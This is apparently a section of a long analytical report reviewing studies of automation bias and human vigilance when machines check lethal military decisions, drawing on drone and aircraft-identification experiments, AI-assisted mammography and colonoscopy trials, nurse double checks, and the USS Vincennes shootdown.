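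The drone-delivery experiment suggests that this officer would feel about as responsible as one without the software, because people with two options felt no less responsible than people with six. The tenth crash is especially relevant because participants with two or four options had chosen an action the software left open, so they could have told themselves that it would have greyed out anything dangerous. Their ratings give no sign that they did.

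Some research suggests that a veto could strengthen the sense of agency. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which a computer carried out people's right commands in a pointing task and ignored their wrong ones. People felt more in control than when the computer carried out every command, apparently because they took credit for the better results. Ueda and colleagues found that help reduced the sense of agency only when automation exceeded about 90%. A veto that blocks 7 strikes in 1,000 is far below that level, but an officer who took credit for errors the software caught might become overconfident.

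The drone-delivery experiment leaves a gap in this reassuring case because it varied the number of options and the software's record at the same time. For people with two options, the software blocked four of the five wrong actions in each of the first nine rounds and left the fifth open. Many of them must have chosen it and crashed a drone, and so learned that an open option could be a bad one. Only the people with one option saw the software make no mistakes until the final crash. They felt less responsible, but the experiment can't show how much of this came from having no choice and how much from seeing nine rounds without a mistake.

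An officer whose software rarely used its veto would have a free choice, like one group. If the software was good or nobody discovered its errors, the officer would also seem to have a flawless partner, like the other group. If felt responsibility depends only on having a choice, the veto should leave it almost intact. If it also depends on the machine's record, it could decline over months in which every strike the software allowed seemed to turn out well. To test which is right, researchers could leave everyone with both options, vary whether the software had made visible mistakes, and ask how responsible people felt after a wrongful strike that it failed to stop. They would also need to record whether people had noticed the evidence against the strike, because the circuit-board inspectors felt fully responsible too.

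An officer's sense of responsibility should fall most clearly when the veto blocks a strike, because the officer then has only one option, as in the group that felt least responsible. If friendly troops die because the weapon did not fire, the officer can truthfully say that the software prevented the shot. When a wrongful strike goes ahead, by contrast, the officer could have held fire.

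## Experiments on lethal decisions with machine advice

For the people under a drone, whether a machine's advice can change an officer's decision to strike matters more than how responsible the officer feels. Four recent studies measured this in simulated military decisions, and their results conflict. American civilians usually deferred to a robot that gave random advice. West Point cadets rarely changed their minds, and Australian officer trainees showed no detectable response to labels on their screens. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information behind it came from software rather than human officers.

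### A robot that was only guessing

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot then gave its own answer, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

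To make the task feel serious, the experimenters first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect innocent people by never firing. The robot told participants that it could process images but could make mistakes. It actually processed no images, and it disagreed with participants in half the rounds regardless of whether they were right. Participants did not learn during the session which answers were correct.

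| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 Americans online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers repeated when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Accuracy therefore fell by 18 points in the laboratory and 24 online, but only in the rounds where the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds the loss was about half that. The laboratory figures also imply that people who had been right gave up their answer about 53% of the time, while people who had been wrong did so about 72% of the time, so they retained some sense of when they might be mistaken. (The online figures don't quite fit together. If 65% of first answers were right in these rounds too, and people gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, as Holbrook and colleagues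 report, at least 44.8% of the final answers should have been right.)

Whether this counts as automation bias is debatable. Once the symbol had vanished, participants had only their memory to rely on, and their average confidence in it was about 55 on a scale of 0 to 100. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), a belief that gave them good reason to switch.

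The students would have found it difficult to infer from the constant disagreement that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have done so. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with them in about 8 rounds out of 12, while this one agreed in 6. Their real mistake was believing that the robot was competent without any evidence. An officer would make the same mistake by accepting a manufacturer's account of a machine check that nobody had tested independently.

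The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. Participants who considered the robot intelligent were more likely to change their answers. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people trusted its competence and were not simply deferring to an authority. This is consistent with Cummings's argument, since she thought people came to treat software as an authority because it was usually right.

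Participants who had first identified enemies changed their minds more readily than those who had first identified allies, so advice to hold fire was more persuasive than advice to shoot. This is somewhat reassuring for a machine veto, which can only push toward holding fire. But when the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by an average of 16 points in both experiments, even though its agreement carried no information. An officer whose strike passes a machine check may become surer of it in the same way.

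### Cadets who could check for themselves

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones with the help of a human or machine adviser. They saw no reason to expect military personnel to differ from the public on this task, though results from civilians may not apply to soldiers. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little experience relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

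The same task later showed a difference between soldiers and civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. They never had to fire, although misidentifying an aircraft in a war could lead to an airliner being shot down.

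Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds and the public in 11.6%. The paper does not explain why its summary tables instead give 14% and 23%. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group. Cadets switched more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested and trained (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The public switched about equally often in both cases.

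Kahn and colleagues then looked at the easier rounds, in which all three features were visible and participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. The cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice.

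The figures for rejecting correct advice probably exaggerate aversion to the AI a great deal. They appear to be percentages of all the easy rounds with an AI adviser, but the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds. If so, the cadets' 229 "rejections" would make up nearly 90% of the rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets who scored 77% in practice are unlikely to have rejected correct advice that often. More likely, Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who kept their first answer, including people whose correct answer the AI had just confirmed. They say that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

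Their result on wrong advice is more robust. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, sex, age, and attitudes to and background in AI. Comparing this with the drone experiment requires counting only the rounds in which wrong advice contradicted a right first answer. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave up a right answer in about 11% of those rounds and the public in about 35%. In the drone experiment, about 53% of the students who were right gave up their answer when the guessing robot contradicted them.

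The public may also have followed the advice because they were often guessing. Their practice scores averaged 52%, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The adjustment should account for some of this, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were volunteers from one American institution, mostly men, and they answered in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar than during the original survey in 2022. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which could explain their caution, but this kind of comparison can't show that the teaching caused it. Background in AI did not predict errors once the researchers had adjusted for the other differences, but they tested only for a steady trend and could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn described.

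### Labels on a gunner's screen

Officer trainees in Australia were even harder to influence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 of them in the role of a gunner who operates a remote weapon to protect a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds and could click the mouse to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

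In one scene, a stranger in military or civilian clothes, holding a rifle or a camera, came out of a cabin towards a member of the team. In the other, a man or woman with a gun or a phone walked past. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones, and the rest had none. The labels were in the style of Athena AI, a classifier that alerts operators to people and objects they must not attack. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be inaccurate.

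The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly, in either scene and at either level of picture quality. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes, perhaps because of the warning or because people prefer a familiar way of judging to a new one.

Trainees often misjudged what they saw in the cabin scene. The published estimates seem to be log-odds, the usual scale for such models, which is the logarithm of the chance of a right decision divided by the chance of a wrong one. On that reading, with the clearer picture, trainees were right about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only 29% of the time when he held a camera, which means they shot roughly seven in ten of the people with cameras. Dobos and colleagues describe the right choice in their scenes as fairly obvious, which is hard to reconcile with these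 figures. An accurate "camera" label would have helped a gunner in this position a great deal.

### What a null result from 81 people can exclude

A result that isn't statistically significant can still hide a real effect, and the published estimates give a rough idea of how large it could be. Let $c$ be the estimate for correct labels and $n$ the estimate for no labels, both measured from the average of the three conditions. The estimate for wrong labels is then $-(c+n)$, so the difference between wrong labels and no labels is

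$$-(c+n)-n = -c-2n.$$

For the clearer version of the cabin scene, $c$ is 0.00 and $n$ is 0.14, so the difference is −0.28. In a clip of medium difficulty, this means trainees were right about 73% of the time without labels and 67% of the time with wrong ones. If each kind of clip appeared equally often, the standard error of the difference is about 0.36, and the 95% range for accuracy with wrong labels is 50% to 80%. This scene alone is therefore compatible with a loss as large as the one the guessing robot caused.

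Combining both scenes at both levels of picture quality narrows the range to between 62% and 82%. The whole experiment is fair evidence against an 18-point loss, but wrong labels could still have lowered accuracy by about 10 points or raised it by nearly as much. The range is probably somewhat wider, because these calculations treat each trainee's several decisions as independent.

Even so, the result would be useful if it applied to a machine veto. In the invented example of 1,000 proposed strikes, a ten-point rise in the officer's miss rate would be far too small to cancel the benefit of the machine key. But the trainees were responding to labels they could compare with the picture, and an officer has no such label to compare when the machine doesn't veto a strike.

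### Aversion to strikes proposed by software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest study, and its participants were the most similar to the people who make such decisions in war. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting. In the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they report strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

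*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, describes a study he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

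The finding matters because legal and ethical writers often assume that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system proposes. It shows that soldiers can trust software less than they trust people, but not that they trust it too little. Suppose, to use invented figures, that officers approve 60% of strikes when software proposes them and 70% of the same strikes when human analysts do, while a careful reviewer would approve only 40%. The officers would favor the analysts over the software and still approve too many of the software's strikes. Approval rates are also a poor measure of care, because an officer can reject a strike without opening a single photograph.

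The effect of more detail is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, the added explanations encouraged participants to evaluate the system's recommendations more thoughtfully. The explanations were useful if they helped participants tell wrongful strikes from legitimate ones, but detail can also reassure people without informing them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could make misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

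Aversion also gives civilians limited protection if software proposes many more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that might find 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. At that rate, officers could reject 99% of the system's proposals and still approve more than 180 a year.

### Why the results differ

The quality of the evidence in front of people probably explains the most. In the drone experiment, the symbol had disappeared and participants had to rely on memory. In the cadets' easy rounds, the wings and tail were visible, and the Australians were watching the person they might shoot. Confidence showed a similar pattern within the drone experiment. Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

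Poor evidence can't be the whole explanation, however. In the cabin scene, Australian trainees made more mistakes when the picture was less clear, but the labels still had no detectable effect. Perhaps the trainees felt sure of what they saw in a blurred picture even when they were wrong. People's confidence may therefore matter more than the quality of their evidence. An officer watching live video of a target might ignore a machine's warning that would have persuaded the same officer if they had only coordinates and a database entry.

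In both the experiment where the machine had the most influence and the one where it had the least, participants were warned that it might err. The robot told participants that it was fallible, and most still deferred to it. The Australians received a similar warning and appeared to ignore the labels. People can't learn from a general warning how often the machine errs, or on what. The cadets were told more specifically how far the adviser had progressed through testing, and they adjusted their trust accordingly.

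The civilians followed bad advice more than the cadets and trainees did, but it is unclear whether military training explains the difference. The cadets and officers in *Split-Second Decisions* had military training too, and bad advice still led them into wrong choices. Training may help people judge an aircraft or a machine's test record without protecting them in every task. To find out, researchers would have to train one randomly chosen group and leave another untrained.

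Drawing on earlier research, Horowitz and Kahn expect people to be warier of algorithms when the stakes are higher. The Israeli result on collateral damage agrees with this, but the drone experiment seems to contradict it, because participants trusted the robot with children's lives. However, caution meant different things in the two tasks. An Israeli participant who doubted the software could spare nearby civilians by declining to approve the strike. Drone participants had reason to fear both wrongly killing and wrongly holding fire, so worrying about the stakes did not help them decide whether to believe the robot. Where they did lean one way, they too leaned away from killing.

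The cadets and the participants in the drone experiment all gave an answer before they heard the machine's. The cadets mostly kept their answers when the machine disagreed, but the drone participants abandoned theirs in more than half of the disagreements. Answering first gives people a view to weigh against the machine's, but this helps little if they have no confidence in their own judgment.

The studies also measured different things. The drone figures are shares of disagreements, the cadets' figures are shares of rounds, and the Israeli figures compare approvals for two sources of information. Counting the same kind of round in each study removes some of the difference between 58% and 3.9%, but the remaining difference is too large for a single rate of automation bias to apply to soldiers in general.

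### From advice to a veto

In all four studies, the machine gave advice but could not block a shot. Faas and colleagues did let software block actions, but on a drone delivering parcels. The studies of lethal decisions show how people respond to a machine's advice after they receive it. They don't test whether people look less carefully beforehand because they expect the machine to check as well, which is the worry about requiring a machine's approval for a shot.

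None of the designs could have detected whether people answer less carefully when they expect a machine to check them. Everyone in the drone experiment knew that the robot would answer next, so their first answers could not be compared with those of people working alone. Kahn and colleagues included rounds without advice, but participants found this out only after they had answered. They also point out that they could not test errors of omission, which people are prone to when a machine stays silent unless it objects.

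Participants in the drone, aircraft and gunner experiments also made only 10 or 12 decisions each, which gave them too little time to become complacent with an unproven adviser.

People who distrust a machine's advice may still rely on it to catch their mistakes. An officer could doubt that software can tell a militia commander from his cousin, and so reject many of the targets it proposes, yet assume it would recognise a red cross on a roof. Similarly, a driver who ignores the car's directions may still glance over their shoulder less often because the car has a blind-spot warning. Relying on the machine as a check also saves the officer effort, whereas rejecting its recommendation leaves them with a decision to make.

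If officers did distrust the veto itself, civilians would get the full benefit of both the officer's check and the machine's. An officer who had no faith in the software would check as carefully as one who worked alone, and the veto would still block the strikes it identified as wrongful. Distrust of machine advice, by contrast, can lead officers to ignore it even when it is good, and Kahn and colleagues count the shooting-down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988 as a case of this. The danger with a veto would be that officers who resented it found ways to switch it off.

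Researchers could adapt the existing experiments to test which kind of reliance or distrust a veto produces. In the drone task, they could tell a random half of the participants that the robot will block the missile if it detects civilians, let the other half work alone, and compare the two groups' first answers. For a harder test, they could use the Israeli replica and have some officers decide alone while others share the decision with software that can veto a strike. The proposed strikes would include some errors that the software can recognise and some that it can't. If officers with the software veto approved more of the strikes with errors it can't recognise than officers deciding alone did, their vigilance would have dropped before the software gave any opinion.

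## Hospital evidence on double checks by people and machines

Hospitals have used double checks on life-and-death decisions for decades, first by two people and later by a person and a machine. They record what happens to patients, so researchers can count the errors that both checkers missed.

Breast screening has some of the best records of double checking. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. Cancer registries later show which women were diagnosed before their next screening. The number of these "interval cancers" is the closest medical equivalent to a count of wrongful strikes that both checkers let through. Radiologists find cancer in only about 6 of every 1,000 women screened, so most of the images they read show no cancer.

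### Older software that marked suspicious spots

American clinics began using computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, in the late 1990s. Radiologists were supposed to read each image before turning on the marks, so the software served as a second check. Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, found that clinics with the software recalled more healthy women and did not find significantly more cancers.

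*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined more than 600,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women whether or not they used the software. Radiologists who used it for only some mammograms missed about 17% of cancers with it and 10% without it. This is the closest hospital evidence that a person can do worse with a machine's help than alone. But the study did not assign mammograms at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

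A smaller test, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, suggests why the software helped so little. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 in which cancer had appeared only after a negative screening. With the software's marks, they identified cancer in 42.1% of the readings where it was present, compared with 32.2% without them. They also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings with the marks and 16.9% without. The software had marked something in 82% of the healthy cases, so a mark was very weak evidence of cancer. Someone who dismisses false marks all day can easily dismiss a true one, and officers might likewise dismiss a veto if it often blocked legitimate strikes.

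### Radiologists who saw a wrong rating

Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists who saw a machine's answer while still forming their own. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of its 40 ratings wrong. When its rating was right, inexperienced radiologists rated the mammogram correctly about 80% of the time and very experienced ones about 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%.

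Every radiologist saw a machine rating for every image, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have done alone. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, both with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI's finding and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases, although there seem to have been only three of them.

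Experience therefore seems to give some protection against false alarms. But in flight simulations, more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Both results make sense if people learn from experience to recognise false alarms, but also learn that a machine is seldom wrong when it raises no alarm.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence in favour of a machine check comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening supported by software. The software first scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read roughly the riskiest tenth and one read the rest.

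Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, explain that radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the software's marks on the image stayed hidden until the end of the reading. Radiologists therefore saw part of the machine's assessment before forming their own view. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, later reported the interval cancers.

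| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The miss rate was 19.5% with the software and 26.2% with two radiologists, and the software cut the number of readings by 44%. The share of healthy women recalled was about the same in both groups.

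The improvement is less clear when measured by the cancers that screening missed. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with the software, but only about 11 fewer emerged before the next screening, and chance could easily explain that difference. So most of the additional cancers probably would not have surfaced by then. Finding them early could still save lives, though some might never have caused harm. The trial is good evidence that software can replace most second readers without causing screening to miss many more cancers, but weaker evidence that it makes screening miss fewer.

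MASAI compared a human working with a machine to two humans, so it can't show what happens when designers add a machine to a single human checker. It also measured the joint result, not how carefully each radiologist looked. A radiologist who saw a low risk score might have paid less attention even if the pair still did well. AJMC, a health-care news outlet, points out that the trial covered only one round of screening and that the software's effect could change over time.

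### The cancers that German software called normal

A German study gives a better view of what radiologists do when software has reassured them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the software.

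The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the worklist before anyone read them. For the most suspicious ones, it gave no help until a radiologist had judged the mammogram clear. It then displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and they recalled about the same share of women either way. Much of the benefit came from the software's alerts. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected more than half of the alerts, so they were not simply accepting them automatically, but finding out how many of the rejected alerts were right will take years of follow-up.

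The software's "normal" tag on a mammogram resembles a "cleared" label on a proposed strike. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag and 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified. This might only mean that clear images are quicker to read. The researchers could not rule that out because they could not time radiologists who worked without the software.

The cancers that the software wrongly tagged normal are more informative, because they correspond to the invisible errors in the earlier invented strike example. In the group where at least one radiologist used the software, radiologists found 20 such cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged normal. In the control group, where neither radiologist used it to read the mammogram, they found 25 among 107,164. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the first group would have found about 36, or 16 more than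 they did.

These figures suggest that the tag made radiologists less careful, but they don't prove it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Radiologists could also see the tags in the worklist before choosing how to read a mammogram, and some switched to their usual viewer for cases without the tag, so the two groups differed. Both groups also referred about 5% of the mammograms tagged normal for a joint decision, which is hard to explain if those using the software had stopped looking.

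Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, the alerts led to 204 diagnoses. People can therefore become less careful and still do better with the machine than they would alone. But the women whose cancers the software can't recognise would be worse off, just as the children in the misrecorded school were.

The software achieved this result partly by withholding the "normal" tag from 43% of all mammograms, although fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that doctors found. Of the 2,881 cancers that doctors found in the whole study, the software had tagged only 45, or 1.6%, as normal. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody yet knows about the cancers that everyone missed. When a machine has such a low miss rate, a person and the machine together can hardly do worse than one careful person alone, however much the person slackens. Radiologists can read the mammograms not tagged normal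 as usual. But a veto that withheld approval from 43% of strikes would stop many legitimate ones, and commanders would probably demand a more permissive setting with a higher miss rate.

### Doctors whose software was switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

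The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648) among patients they examined without the software. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software on. That was 3 points lower than when they worked alone before the software arrived, though chance could explain the difference. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, software raised detection by an average of 8 points.

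The doctors knew when the software was off, so they can't have been relying on it to catch what they missed. If the software caused the decline, it must have changed their habits or skills. That would be a different problem from the one in the effort model, where operators choose to check less carefully when they have the machine and resume careful checking as soon as they lose it.

The study has no control group, however, and other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The patients were slightly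 younger in the second period, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for both.

The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly smaller or less dangerous growths.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was no different from their starting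 level after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they used such software, a habit that might carry over from one day to the next. The studies also used different measures. If the Polish doctors mainly missed very small polyps, a count of those over 5 millimetres would barely show it.

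An air force whose operators switched between drones with and without a veto would be more like the Polish clinics than the Norwegian ones. Neither study lasted long enough to rule out the moral deskilling that Vallor describes.

### Independent and primed checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse knows it, perhaps because the first has asked, "Five millilitres, right?"

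Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses at an Australian children's hospital as they gave more than 5,000 doses. The nurses nearly always double-checked when the hospital required it, but only about 1% of these checks were independent. Nurses who did a primed check made errors about as often as nurses who checked alone. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they worked better.

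*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, notes that a documented check isn't necessarily independent or attentive. Hospital records would therefore not reveal when nurses failed to check independently or attentively. The review lists interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip checks.

Two people can miss an error even when they go through every step together. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error and didn't notice it. This resembles the "looking but not seeing" of the circuit-board inspectors, although an emergency leaves people much less time.

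Other evidence is more favourable to double checks. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* linked them to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. But it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two nurses make fewer errors than one, partly because most studies had not established whether the checks were independent.

An officer who sees "no violation found" before reviewing a strike is primed in the same way as the nurse. Breast screening shows that software can check independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which the software read mammograms alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. If its score was high enough, the mammogram went to a joint meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus the software did better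 than the usual two radiologists. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the software and one radiologist also found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and recalled 4% fewer women.

### From screening to strikes

Hospitals find out about many of their mistakes. A biopsy soon shows whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and registries later reveal cancers that screening missed. The makers of the German software could train and test it on more than 2 million images and set its thresholds using past cases. After an air strike, however, investigators may never reach the site or learn who died. An officer could approve wrongful strikes for months without finding out, and the makers of the software that checked them might not find out either. People in the loafing experiments stayed careful when they expected individual feedback, so officers who get none might slacken more than radiologists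 do.

Radiologists often read a mammogram in half a minute, so they are not always slower than an officer, but when in doubt they can consult colleagues or recall the woman for another test, and a short delay seldom does much harm. An officer who is unsure may have to fire or lose the target. The simulated resuscitations resemble this situation more closely than breast screening does.

Unlike tumours, enemies can also adapt to the software. If they learned that a machine veto recognised hospital emblems but relied on old database entries, they could store weapons under the emblems or plant false reports that led to strikes on civilians. The share of wrongful strikes that the machine misses could then rise sharply from the low level found in testing. Enemies could also try to disable the software. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that if a cyber-attack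 takes AI away from doctors who are used to it, they may perform worse than they did before they had it.

Software may need adjusting after it has been tested, even when no opponent is trying to fool it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software found more cancers than the first human reader in a test on 115,973 past British mammograms. When 12 sites then ran it on live cases without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the test data that the software's threshold needed adjusting. Conditions change faster in a city at war than in a breast clinic, so software that checks lethal decisions may need adjusting more often.

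The hospital studies also provide little evidence about moral buffering, because they measured what staff found, not how responsible they felt. Allan Tucker, another computer scientist in the Science Media Centre's collection, thinks AI could put experts under pressure to agree with it, because they would have to defend overruling it if they turned out to be wrong. An officer who refuses a strike that the software has approved could face the same pressure from a commander. Holding people to account made them more careful in Skitka's experiments, but it could make them more deferential to the machine if superiors question only the decisions that go against it.

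Finally, the number of women who need screening doesn't depend on how quickly radiologists can read mammograms. When MASAI cut the number of readings by 44%, radiologists could spend the saved time on other patients. But a headquarters that saved as much of its officers' time could use it to propose more strikes.

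## Military cases from the Vincennes to Minab

Outsiders learn about real military decisions to fire mostly from disasters that led to inquiries or leaks. Writers on human control of weapons often cite the American attack on an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, Israel's use of the Lavender program in Gaza, and the bombing of an Iranian school in 2026. The machine did a different job in each case, so some cases are much more relevant to a machine veto than others.

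### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed an Iranian fighter was descending towards them, but the airliner was climbing after take-off. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

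The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a Navy system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. In its account, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew did not seem to recognise this and reported a descending military aircraft. Cummings blames a poor display.

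The official American investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives more support to Cummings. The ship's recordings showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily and had sent a type of transponder code that airliners use. Military aircraft could send the same type, so the code did not prove that the flight was civilian. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a small display more than once and compare the numbers. The evidence was in the computer, but the crew did not overrule a clear identification of the flight as a civilian airliner, because they did not see one.

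Several people examined the aircraft in the few minutes before the launch, and Fogarty's team suspected that stress had made them misread the data. Nothing suggests that they looked less carefully because they expected Aegis to stop a mistaken shot, so the case isn't evidence of reduced vigilance.

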